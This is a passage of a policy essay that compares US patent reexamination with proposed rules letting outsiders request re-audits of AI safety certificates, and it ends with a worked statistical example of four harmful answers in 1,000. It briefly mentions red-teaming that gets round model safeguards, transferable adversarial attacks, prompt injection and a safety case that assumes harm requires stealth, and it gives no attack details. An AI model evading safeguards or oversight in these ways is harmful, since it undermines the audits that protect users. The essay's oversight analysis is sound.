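Two newer California laws let the state act against bad auditors, but neither lets it reopen their findings. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a "voluntary framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, or IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state disclaims any endorsement of the systems IVOs examine.

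The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take account of poor adherence to standards, material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, weak record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or honesty. The law contains no complaint procedure, although the agency could presumably add one. It also doesn't specify what would happen to an IVO's past audits if it lost its designation.

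SB 813 does allow an audit to be challenged in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, so the injured person can bring evidence that the audit was wrong. The court then has to decide the case, but only after the harm has happened. The critic, whom the 40 answers did not injure, could not use this route. A judgment would also settle only who pays for one harm and would not change the audit report.

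The companion law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), does let individuals report an auditor's misconduct online. By 1 January 2029 the agency must open a public register of AI auditors, and from then on only registered auditors may audit the systems and controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency "may investigate" reports and can remove an auditor that has broken the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the violation or contest the removal.

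The critic would have trouble using this route too, because they would have to show something worse than a mistake, such as a conflict of interest or a failure to follow recognised standards, and an honest and careful auditor can still be wrong. AB 1405 would still help anyone who later got a re-audit, because auditors must describe the limits of each audit in their reports and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

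The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July, would make large developers hire a verifier each year to report on whether they had followed their own safety frameworks and whether their public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. From 2029 verifiers would need accreditation, which a state office could revoke, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Outsiders would have no way to trigger a new report within the year. The bill might still have helped in the OpenAI dispute, since the verifier would have had to decide whether the company had complied and point out where the framework was unclear.

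The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, could block or displace much of this. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably block New York's bill and might displace SB 53, depending on how courts read "new". SB 813 and AB 1405 look safer because their duties fall on auditors. If the federal bill passed in its present form, outsiders might lose SB 53's reporting channel and gain a federal one that is just as discretionary.

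### European complaints, certificates and alerts

Unlike the American laws, the European Union's AI Act requires an authority to at least take an outsider's complaint into account. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The European Commission's AI Office has the powers of such an authority when the same company made both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

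The authority must handle the complaint under its own procedures, but the AI Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or set a deadline. National administrative law may give complainants further rights. The EU's older data protection law requires the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and lets them go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

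A complaint can still lead to something like a re-audit. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to consider that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. This resembles the patent office's duty to act on a substantial new question of patentability, except that the AI Act gives complainants no right to a decision on whether their complaint meets the threshold.

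Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model (downstream providers) have a separate right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but an independent researcher, like the critic, does not qualify. The complaint must give reasons, including the relevant facts and the provisions that the model's provider has allegedly broken. Downstream providers are well placed to notice faults because they test the model in their own products, but they may hesitate to accuse a provider they depend on for access.

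The Act's closest equivalent to a granted patent is the certificate that a notified body, an independent assessor designated under the Act, issues for some high-risk AI systems. A certificate can last four or five years, depending on the type of system, so a mistake in one could do damage for much longer than under a six-month cycle. If the notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. As with the FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports, the duty to act begins only when the certifier itself concludes something is wrong.

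Article 44 also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued", but does not specify who may appeal. The Commission's 2021 proposal limited appeals to parties with a legitimate interest in the decision, and the final Act dropped those words. An outsider could argue that anyone may now appeal, but providers whose certificates a notified body has refused or withdrawn are more likely to use the procedure. Nobody is likely to settle this question soon, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

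Even then, many systems will have no certificate to challenge. Providers may do their own assessments of most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. General-purpose models, including the one in the invented case, do not go through this kind of certification.

For those models, the Act relies partly on a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission set up the panel on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, TNW reports. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but does not require it to. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from the provider.

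The critic could send the 40 harmful answers to a panel member, who would be able to judge them. The Commission would also find an alert from the panel much harder to ignore than a letter from a stranger. But the panel has no duty to consider outside submissions, and a fault in one chat product may not count as an EU-level risk.

### Where an outsider can force a decision

In the table, an outsider is anyone other than the developer, the auditor or the authority. The first row gives patent reexamination for comparison.

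| Regime | How an outsider can inform someone | Whether an outsider can oblige a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patent reexamination | Anyone may file a request | Yes: the office must decide within three months whether to reexamine |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anyone may report a critical safety incident, which the Under Secretary "may review" | Not the public; a state attorney general can get a ruling on redactions within 30 days |
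| California SB 53 | Anyone may report a critical safety incident or write to the Attorney General | No |
| California SB 813 | No complaint procedure | Only by suing over harm, where the audit is one piece of evidence |
| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | Individuals may report an auditor's misconduct | No: the agency "may investigate" |
| New York A. 11636 (bill) | No complaint procedure | No |
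| EU: complaint to a market surveillance authority | Anyone may allege an infringement | The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline and promises no decision |
| EU: complaint by a downstream provider | Companies that build on a general-purpose model may complain to the AI Office | The Act sets no deadline and promises no decision |
| EU: certificates for high-risk systems | Anyone may write to the notified body | Unclear: the Act requires an appeal procedure but does not say who may use it |
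| EU: qualified alerts | Anyone may try to persuade the scientific panel | No: the panel need not send an alert, and the Commission need not act on one |

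## Who should be allowed to ask for a re-audit?

Almost anyone may request a patent reexamination. A similar rule would probably suit AI re-audits, as long as requesters had to provide evidence that someone else could reproduce. Employees and injured people can seldom do that, so an accredited organisation would have to file for them. Even with a broad right to file, most people who would gain from a successful challenge have little reason to pay for it, and some of those best placed to file would understandably want to stay anonymous.

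### What "any person" covers

The USPTO's rule lets "any person" request a reexamination unless an earlier review bars them. The requester doesn't need to have been injured, sell a competing product or have a dispute with the owner. A retired engineer who came across the 1952 patent could file against the mug patent even if he had never sold a mug. Companies and government bodies also count as persons, according to the passage of the office's manual in BlueIron's *Who can file a request for ex parte reexamination?* (2024).

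A requester can stay anonymous by paying a registered practitioner, meaning a lawyer or agent on the patent office's register, to file the request. The practitioner's name goes on the public file, but the client's does not. The USPTO's manual lists attorneys who don't name their client among the likely users of the procedure. Sterne Kessler notes that people who file for themselves have to give their names.

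IPO's *Proposed Real-Party-in-Interest Disclosure Requirements for Ex Parte Reexamination Requests* (2026), a comment from an association of patent-owning companies, explains why a firm might want to keep its name off a request. The firm may fear that the patent owner will sue in return, may not want rivals to learn what it plans to build, or may buy from the owner or sell to it. In 1980, the House Judiciary Committee similarly warned that competitors might hesitate to send in prior art if they had to identify themselves.

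### Who cannot file

The main exception is estoppel, which Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Proposes Rule to Require Disclosure of EPRx Real Party in Interest* describes. Once the Patent Trial and Appeal Board issues a final written decision in an inter partes or post-grant review, the challenger may not request reexamination of the same claims on any ground that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in that review. In practice this restricts challengers that lost, since the others have no reason to file again. Inter partes review and reexamination allow the same grounds, so a losing challenger usually has few left to raise. If the office refused to hear the earlier petition, there was no final decision, and the challenger can still request reexamination.

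The bar also covers the challenger's real party in interest and its "privies", parties with legal ties to the challenger close enough that its case counts as theirs. Those ties can be hard to judge. US*MADE's *Comments by the U.S. Manufacturers Association for Development and Enterprise* (2026) objects to a 2019 board decision that treated a manufacturer as a privy of its customers because they had business agreements and a common interest in defeating the patent. On that reasoning, the small firm might lose its own chance to file if a shop that sold the firm's mugs had challenged the patent and lost.

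Patent owners do invoke the bar. Finnegan (2023) describes a dispute in which the office ordered a reexamination in February 2022 and the owner, Lisk, petitioned to undo the order. Lisk alleged that a company called GITS was behind the request and that an earlier inter partes review barred the request. When a request is anonymous, the owner may not know whom to accuse.

Federal agencies face a different limit. In *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency is not a "person" who may petition for the newer, trial-like patent reviews. Return Mail had accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for handling undeliverable letters. The Postal Service first requested a reexamination, and the patent office confirmed the patent. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the Postal Service then tried one of the newer reviews,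 and the board cancelled the claims. The Court reversed that result, partly because courts generally presume that "person" excludes the government. The majority also thought it awkward to make a patent owner fight one federal agency in front of another.

Even after the ruling, the patent office still accepts agencies' requests for reexamination, in which the agency takes no part after filing. But a re-audit should probably keep the requester involved. That would bring the awkwardness back if, say, a federal health agency challenged a finding before the Under Secretary. A re-audit law should list the public bodies that may file instead of relying on the word "person".

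### Filing a request and appealing the result

Someone with no stake in a patent can start a case at the patent office but usually can't take it to court. Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit, requested an inter partes reexamination of a patent on human embryonic stem cells because it thought the patent burdened publicly funded research. The office upheld the patent. The statute of the time gave requesters a right to appeal, but in *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), the federal appeals court for patent cases dismissed the appeal. The US Constitution allows federal courts to hear only real disputes, so an appellant must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Consumer Watchdog had no such injury, since it did no stem cell work, planned none, and merely disliked the office's decision.

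That limit applies to courts, not agencies, so Congress could let anyone request a re-audit. But it could not guarantee an uninjured researcher an appeal of the outcome in federal court. The developer could appeal, because losing a safety finding would cost it money.

Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by adding an appeal inside the agency. A state could also allow appeals to its own courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule on injury. The court in Consumer Watchdog's case observed that the group had received the chance to take part that the statute promised, so a requester who never got a decision the law required might have a better claim than one who got a wrong decision.

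### The 2026 proposal to name requesters

On 22 July 2026 the USPTO proposed to end full anonymity for outside requesters. According to its bulletin, every outside requester would have to identify itself and all the real parties in interest to the office, which would keep the names confidential on request. At present the practitioner only certifies that estoppel does not bar the client. The office proposed a similar rule in 2012 but adopted the certification requirement instead.

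IPWatchdog's *USPTO Proposes Rule to Require Statement of RPIs* gives the office's reasons for trying again. The office says it receives "a significant number" of requests against patents that have already been through a review, and it can't check for estoppel without knowing who is asking. Because people can disagree about who counts as a real party in interest, even an honest certificate may be wrong. The office also expects the names to help it deal with fraud.

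The proposal drew 26 comments, which *Commenters Split on USPTO Proposal to Require RPI Disclosure for Reexams* (McDermott, 2026) describes as sharply divided. *Commenters oppose USPTO proposal to force disclosure in reexamination requests* (Robertson, 2026) reports that trade groups overwhelmingly opposed the proposal and several operating companies supported it.

C4IP (2026), a coalition chaired by two former heads of the patent office, makes a good case for the rule. A requester may sincerely believe that estoppel doesn't apply when the office would conclude from the same facts that it does, and C4IP thinks the office should decide. Otherwise owners have to defend their patents twice on the same grounds. C4IP reads "any person" as defining who may file, which leaves the office free to ask filers questions. It also cites Senator Jon Kyl, who expected in 2011 that requesters would have to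 identify themselves to the office.

Opponents reply that the office has not shown a problem. BSA (2026), a software trade group, says the office could have counted how many requests arrive soon after a final decision, or how often the same lawyers file both challenges. BSA thinks requests have risen because the office now refuses so many petitions for inter partes review. The PTAB Bar Association (2026), whose members represent both owners and challengers, adds that anyone willing to sign a false certificate would also submit a false list of names. That is a fair answer to the worry about fraud, but it doesn't address C4IP's point about honest mistakes.

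Confidentiality is the other main dispute. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, points out in *Comments of Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that the office exposed the home addresses of 60,819 trademark filers for more than three years. Small firms would have the most to fear from a leak, and they paid the reduced fee in 174 of the 452 requests in fiscal year 2025. Opponents of the rule disagree about whether freedom-of-information law would protect the names. The PTAB Bar Association thinks the patent statute's promise of confidentiality is enough, but ACT thinks it may not be, because Congress re-enacted that promise in 2011 without the express reference that a 2009 law requires.

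A narrower rule that applied only when a final decision already exists on the same claims would give the office most of what it needs, since estoppel cannot arise without one. The PTAB Bar Association and IPO both suggest versions of this. IPO says that only a small percentage of requests in fiscal year 2026 concerned patents with an earlier review, and that even fewer followed a final decision. The broader rule would mainly help with a separate proposal, not yet final, to block inter partes review of patents that have survived a reexamination. C4IP's *Fact Check* (2026) still called the naming rule a proposal on 18 September, and the office does not appear to have adopted it by early December.

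A body that ran AI re-audits would have a better reason than the patent office to want the requester's name, because it may need to ask how the requester ran the tests. It could keep the name from the developer, but the developer might still identify the requester by searching its records for the account that sent the same prompt 10,000 times. A 1952 patent gives no such clue to who found it. To protect the critic in the invented case, the body would have to repeat the test from its own account and withhold the critic's exact wording and dates from the developer.

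### Why too few people pay for a challenge

When a challenger gets a patent cancelled, everyone else who wanted to use the invention benefits without paying for the challenge. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges analyse this problem in *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (2004). Suppose ten firms pay royalties on the mug patent, and each would save $50,000 if it were cancelled. A reexamination costs about $28,545, made up of the standard $13,545 fee and about $15,000 for a lawyer, the median charge that ACT cites. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the ten firms together can expect to save $150,000, but a firm acting alone can expect to save only $15,000, which is less than the cost, so it won't file.

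Farrell and Merges add that firms paying the same royalty on each item can pass much of it on to their customers, which further weakens their motive to challenge the patent. The owner stands to lose all ten royalties, so it has ten times as much reason to fight as any one firm. The firms could share the cost of a challenge, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

A competitor that the owner has already sued has much more at stake, which helps explain why so many reexaminations concern patents in litigation. Outsiders sometimes file for profit too. In 2020 the patent office refused to hear Intel's petitions against patents owned by VLSI, which was suing Intel. A jury then ordered Intel to pay $2.18 billion, though an appeals court later set the award aside. Two outsiders that VLSI had not sued filed petitions largely copied from Intel's, and the office's board found all the challenged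 claims invalid, as US*MADE recounts. One of the two, OpenSky, had a sound case even though the office's director found that it had abused the process by seeking money from both VLSI and Intel.

The incentive problem for AI depends on how much a test costs. If using a model cost $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a critic could collect 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each for $50, which many people would pay out of curiosity. But hardly anyone would spend the $400,000 of computing credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents, even if it made millions of users safer. Expensive tests will therefore need public or charitable money, or a refund for requesters who turn out to be right.

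Competitors also have worse incentives here than in patent reexamination. A firm that defeats a bad patent frees its rivals too, and it gains little if the patent survives. A developer that challenges a rival's safety finding may win customers from the accusation alone, even if the re-audit later confirms the finding. Developers might hold back, though, because exposing a rival's weakness could expose their own. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found that attacks written for one model often worked on others.

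### Who would file against an AI system

Seven groups seem most likely to want a re-audit. The entries below are judgements about the typical member of each group.

| Filer | Knowledge | Motive | Conflict of interest | Exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Good at testing, with little inside information | Public benefit and reputation | Some: alarming results attract attention and funding | High: account bans and legal threats |
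| User | Sees odd behaviour but seldom knows how common it is | A bad experience | Usually little | Some: may lose the account |
| Deployer | Sees failures across many customers | Avoiding liability | Some: may want to blame the developer for its own mistakes | High: depends on the developer for the model |
| Injured person | Knows one failure in detail | Compensation, or sparing others | Some: may want evidence for a lawsuit | Low: often in open dispute already |
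| Competitor | Expert, with ample computing power | Winning customers | Severe | Low, though the rival may file in return |
| Employee | Knows of internal tests and unreported incidents | Conscience, or a grievance | Varies: may own shares or be leaving for a rival | Severe: dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Public body | May have incident reports and legal powers | Legal duty | Some: political pressure | Low |

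The people who know most about a system's faults tend to take the greatest risk by asking for a re-audit. An employee who has seen an internal test that contradicts the auditor's finding could lose a career by mentioning it. A deployer may have thousands of complaints on file but depend on the developer because no other supplier's model suits its product. Competitors are knowledgeable and safe from retaliation, and they can usefully test each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 and published the results, although both had agreed to the tests.

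A conflict of interest is a reason to check a requester's evidence but seldom a reason to refuse it. The board could judge OpenSky's petition without trusting OpenSky, because it could read the old documents itself. Similarly, a re-auditor could rerun a competitor's prompts, but it would have to decide whether to believe an employee's account of a meeting. The re-audit body should therefore ask every requester to disclose, in confidence, who is paying and what they stand to gain, and give these disclosures the most weight when it cannot reproduce the evidence.

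### Legal protection for researchers and employees

A right to request a re-audit would be of little use to a researcher who could not lawfully collect the evidence. AI companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, as he and Gary Marcus recount in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

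*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts. To carry out this second promise, they could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal. The second promise matters more for re-audits, because a ban takes effect immediately and can stop the researcher from repeating the test.

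HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise of this kind for AI research in January 2026. It protects researchers only from companies that choose to adopt it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to adopt it. A re-audit law could fix this by letting a company hold a safety finding only if it makes both promises.

Existing US law gives researchers less protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime statute. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover researchers who get a chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas, since that might not count as a security flaw. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the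 obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

Employees have somewhat better protection in California, where SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. This might not protect an employee who knew only that an auditor's sample was too small. The auditor's staff would be more likely to notice that, but they work for a different company and would need a separate rule. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, proposed federal protection that would also cover contractors.

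### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would let anyone file with whatever evidence they had. Nobody would have to guess in advance who will notice a fault, and a parent reading a child's chat history may see something that no auditor thought to test. But popular chat products have hundreds of millions of users, and nobody can tell from a screenshot of one bad answer whether the model fails once in ten attempts or once in a million. The re-audit body could spend most of its time on complaints it couldn't judge. A patent reexamination request must include documents and a claim-by-claim explanation, so patents are not really a precedent for such a loose rule.

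A rule closer to the patent model would accept a request from anyone with reproducible evidence, meaning a test the re-auditor could repeat. Critics could file without a degree, an employer or anyone's permission, and the re-auditor could mostly ignore their motives. But this rule would exclude many injured people, who know of one failure and can't say how to reproduce it, and employees whose evidence is a memo. It would also be dangerous for the gravest risks, because an amateur trying to prove that a model helps people make a biological weapon would have to obtain that help and send it to somebody.

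Limiting requests to accredited bodies, such as universities, consumer groups and public agencies, would deal with that danger, because the accrediting authority could require secure premises and trained staff. Those bodies could also file for employees without naming them, and pay for expensive tests that benefit everyone a little. Britain already has a similar system, the "super-complaint", which lets consumer groups chosen by the government raise a problem with a market and obliges the regulator to publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. But a government close to the industry could refuse to accredit its harshest critics, and accredited groups that relied on developers for money or access might hesitate to request a re-audit. An outsider who found a fault that all the accredited bodies had missed could not request one either.

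The second rule looks best for most cases, with accredited bodies as an additional route for evidence that is dangerous, confidential or impossible to repeat. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from approved "trusted flaggers", but also to accept reports from everyone else. With both routes available, the critic could file the 40 harmful answers alone. An employee who had seen the same failure in an internal test could take the memo to a university or consumer group, which would file the request in its own name.

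## How strong must the new evidence be?

A request for patent reexamination has to raise an important question that the patent office has not already answered, but it doesn't have to prove that the patent is invalid. The same test would suit AI safety findings fairly well, although the evidence would often be a small sample of a model's answers, which can mislead in ways that the old documents used in patent reexamination cannot. The right threshold for a re-audit also depends on how much harm a mistaken finding could do, which is not part of the patent test.

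### Important and not already decided

Congress did not define "substantial new question of patentability", so the patent office and the courts have worked out its meaning case by case. USPTO's *Criteria for Deciding Request Filed under 35 U.S.C. 302* gives a two-part working definition. First, there must be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable examiner would consider the older patent or publication important in deciding whether a claim is patentable. Second, the office must not have already settled the same question in the original examination or a later review. According to Sterne Kessler's *Historical Development of Substantial New Question*, the office borrowed the first part from one of its rules about what applicants must disclose.

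In the mug case, the 1952 patent would pass both parts if the examiner had never seen a mug with a sealing lid. If the examiner had already studied a 1948 patent with the same lid and seal and still allowed the claim, the 1952 patent would be "cumulative", meaning that it adds nothing to what the office has considered. The office would then refuse the request.

USPTO's *Decision under 35 U.S.C. 303 on Request for Reexamination* requires an examiner who refuses a request to explain, for each document, why it is cumulative, why it doesn't count as prior art, why a reasonable examiner would not find it important, or why the office's earlier use of it rules it out. The examiner must also answer each argument based on the documents and confer with at least two colleagues before refusing. The requester therefore learns what was missing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the critic could not expect such an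 explanation from an IVO.

### Less than a prima facie case

A reexamination request can be granted without a prima facie case, which is one strong enough to win if the other side offers no answer. The USPTO tells examiners that they may find a substantial new question even if they would not necessarily reject the claim. If the 1952 patent showed a mug and a removable lid but left it unclear whether the lid sealed, the examiner might order a reexamination and still confirm the claim.

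The office relies here on *In Re Berwyn E. Etter* (1985), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Etter had patented a method of reading utility meters with a portable computer that printed the bill on the spot. Anthony Goodfellow, who had been refused a licence, requested a reexamination in 1982 and cited three older patents. The examiner rejected every claim as obvious. Etter argued that the office should have presumed his patent valid, as a court would, but the judges disagreed. They wrote in a footnote that a requester has "simply to show a basis for issuance of the order", which is different from proving invalidity in court.

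Three judges agreed with the result, but Judge Nies, writing for them, called the threshold "low" and objected that once a reexamination began, the office did not confine itself to the new question. An examiner could use documents the office had already seen to reject claims that the request had never put in doubt. She suggested limiting each reexamination to the question that justified it.

Her suggestion would make sense for AI. A developer would have less reason to object to a low threshold if a request about toxic gas could not also reopen the auditor's findings on hacking.

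### How the meaning of "new" changed

The second part of the test has caused more trouble in court. Recreative Technologies owned a patent on a towel that hangs from a golf bag and has a brush attached. It sued a competitor, which requested a reexamination and cited eight documents as new. The examiner ordered the reexamination but used none of the eight, and instead rejected several claims as obvious in light of an older document called Ota. Recreative had already overcome the same objection, based on the same document, in the original examination.

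The Federal Circuit reversed the patent office in *In Re Recreative Technologies Corp* (1996). Congress had authorised reexamination only for new questions, partly so that nobody could use it to harass patent owners, and this question was old. The court went further a year later in *In Re Portola Packaging Inc*, holding that a document could not raise a new question if the office had already considered that document in relation to the same or broader claims. The judges presumed that an examiner who had looked at a document had noticed everything in it that mattered.

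That presumption was unrealistic, given how little time examiners have, and Congress rejected it in 2002. The amended statute allows a substantial new question to rest on a document the office has already seen. The requester must still offer a material new argument about the document or a material new interpretation of it, not just complain that the examiner judged badly.

The Federal Circuit's *In re Swanson* (2008) shows how the amended rule works. The patent covered a test strip that detects a substance in a fluid such as blood or urine. The original examiner had cited an older patent, Deutsch, only as an example of a chemical reaction the strip could use. Abbott Laboratories, which held a licence, later sued Syntron Bioresearch. Syntron argued that Deutsch described the whole method, but the jury found that it had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence, as courts require. Syntron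 then took Deutsch to the patent office, which requires only a preponderance of the evidence, and won.

The court upheld the office's decision. Whether Deutsch described the whole method was a new question because the office had never considered it, even though a jury had. The judges told the office to check its records for how the examiner had used a document, not just whether the document was in the file.

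This still leaves much to judgement. Sterne Kessler's *Deja Vu at the CRU* reviews 70 decisions on requests filed in May and June 2026 and concludes that a different list of documents may not be enough if the question is materially the same. A request that overlaps with an earlier challenge can still succeed if it applies the documents differently. One patent had already been through two inter partes reviews and a reexamination, but the office found new teachings in the latest request because nobody had submitted those documents to it before.

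Sterne Kessler also looked at the papers that owners may now file before the office decides. In 11 cases the examiners considered the owner's arguments and found a substantial new question anyway. Owners did better when they could point to a plain error, and two successfully disputed whether a document counted as prior art. A developer should probably have a similar chance to correct the facts before anyone orders a re-audit, since the critic may have tested the wrong version of the model, for example.

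### Two higher thresholds

A challenger must show more in the trial-like procedures. Under section 314 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, the director may start an inter partes review only if the petition and any response from the owner show "a reasonable likelihood that the petitioner would prevail" on at least one claim. For post-grant review, section 324 of the same title requires that at least one claim be "more likely than not" unpatentable. The post-grant standard is a little easier to meet than it sounds, because the director considers what the petition would prove if nobody rebutted it.

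Neither section gives a percentage, but "more likely than not" means above 50 percent. "Reasonable likelihood" presumably means something less, since Congress chose different words for the two procedures in the same 2011 law. The test for reexamination is whether an examiner would want to consider the document, regardless of the chance of winning.

The office has granted about 92 percent of reexamination requests since 1981. IPWatchdog puts the traditional rate at around 95 percent, and the legal news service Law360 (2026) reports a rate above 95 percent in recent years, though refusals have become more common since April 2026. The fee and the required claim-by-claim explanation discourage people with weak evidence from filing, so the high rate doesn't prove that the test has no effect. But more than a fifth of third-party reexaminations leave every claim intact, so the test still lets in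 many challenges to patents that turn out to be sound.

The rate for inter partes review is much lower. McGann and colleagues report that the office took up 28.2 percent of petitions between October 2025 and February 2026. But this gap is weak evidence of how the two thresholds differ, because the director can refuse a strong petition for other reasons and was doing so unusually often.

### Five kinds of evidence about an AI system

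By analogy with the patent rules, a re-audit body could ask whether a reasonable auditor would consider the new evidence important in deciding whether the safety claim is true, and whether the original audit already answered the question it raises. The body would have to accept more kinds of evidence than the patent office does. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence in safety cases, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from real use. Most evidence an outsider could offer would fit one of the five rows below.

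| Evidence | Important when | Repeats the record when |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | It contradicts a step in the safety case, or comes with enough usage data to estimate a rate | The certificate already allows for occasional failures of that kind |
| Reproducible failure | A fair sample of prompts fails more often than the limit | The auditor found the same failure and counted it |
| New testing method | It makes this system fail in ways the old method missed | The requester only points out that a better method exists |
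| Error in the original tests | Correcting it could change the result | The auditor considered the point and explained its decision |
| Changed conditions of use | The certificate covers conditions that the auditor never tested | The auditor tested those conditions |

A news report of one harmful answer would not contradict the one-in-1,000 certificate, which allows for some harmful answers. An incident matters more when it undermines the argument that the system is safe. For example, Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the assumption that severe harm would require great stealth. A single incident of severe harm without stealth would be a reason to re-examine that safety case, however rare such incidents were.

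Reproducible failures are closer to what a rate-based certificate covers, but they must come from a fair sample of prompts. The critic's original 40 harmful answers don't meet this requirement because they all came from one prompt.

A change in AI testing standards is much like a change in the legal standard for patents. In 2007 the Supreme Court's *KSR* decision made it easier to find an invention obvious. The USPTO does not treat that change alone as a new question, and a requester who relies on a document the office has already considered must use the decision to analyze it in a materially new way. Similarly, a new industry standard that called for 10,000 test prompts should not by itself reopen a finding based on 3,000. Otherwise, every improvement in testing would reopen every certificate. The requester should have to run the better test and report the results.

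Failures found by the better test should count for more than the patent parallel suggests. A patent examiner asks what the public knew on the filing date, which later discoveries cannot change, whereas a safety claim about a deployed model concerns how it will behave for people using it now. Lee and colleagues note that some unexpected behaviour emerges only in testing that resembles deployment, such as a model's response to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into text the model reads). Such a fault is equally dangerous to users whether or not the auditor could have found it.

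An error in the original tests can be both the easiest evidence to collect and the most damaging. Suppose the auditor's scoring software marked one harmful answer as harmless. With one failure in 3,000 prompts, the auditor could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630, so the original data would no longer support the certificate. As in the test-strip case, the material is old but nobody has read it properly. If the auditor's report had discussed that answer and explained why its instructions would not work, the critic would need an argument the auditor had not considered, such as a chemist's demonstration that the instructions would work.

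Changed conditions are harder to classify. An auditor may have tested a model in a chat window before a company connected it to web search. If the certificate covers "the model in ordinary use", the critic can argue that nobody tested an important part of the claim. If it covers only the chat window, the certificate may still be true, and the fault lies with whoever relies on it for something else.

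A failed audit by another auditor would also be strong evidence. Under the patent office's manual, an earlier decision by the office against a claim usually means that a substantial new question exists. This could happen when the owner applied for a corrected patent and gave up after the examiner rejected the claim. The AI equivalent would be a developer that hired a second auditor, failed its test and cancelled the contract, which an employee might know about even though outsiders seldom would.

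All of this depends on knowing what the auditor did. In the test-strip case, the patent office could check the original examiner's letters, which are public. But audit reports may be heavily redacted, and then a requester cannot tell whether evidence is new. It would be fairer if the requester had to show only that the evidence is important, and the auditor had to show from its own records that it had already dealt with the question.

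### Four harmful answers in 1,000

Suppose the chat model is certified to give harmful answers at most 0.1 percent of the time, based on a test of about 3,000 prompts that produced none. The critic, whose earlier evidence came from a single prompt, now writes 1,000 different prompts of the kind the certificate describes, tries each one once, and gets four harmful answers.

If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 would contain one harmful answer on average. The chance of getting exactly *k* of them is

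C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000 − *k*),

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 1,000. Adding up the chances for zero, one, two and three harmful answers gives about 98.1 percent, which leaves 1.9 percent for four or more. If the true rate were below the limit, as the developer would hope, the critic's result would be even less likely.

The calculation measures how surprising the evidence would be if the rate were 0.1 percent, so it does not show that the certificate has a 98.1 percent chance of being wrong. To judge the certificate itself, the re-audit body also needs to know how likely the evidence would be if the model were worse than certified, and how much reason there was to doubt the certificate beforehand.

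At a rival rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of exactly four harmful answers is 19.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent at the certified limit. The evidence is therefore about 12.8 times as likely at the rival rate, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. If there was a 5 percent chance before the request that the model failed at the higher rate, the odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 12.8 gives 64 to 95, which is a probability of about 40 percent.

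Evidence that raises the doubt from 5 to 40 percent meets the lowest threshold, because a reasonable auditor would surely want to consider it. It arguably also meets "reasonable likelihood". It fails "more likely than not", though the same evidence would have passed if the doubt had started at 8 percent.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Each figure is the probability, after the critic's test, that the model fails at the rival rate.

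| Doubt before the request | Rival rate 0.4% | Rival rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 40% | 24% |
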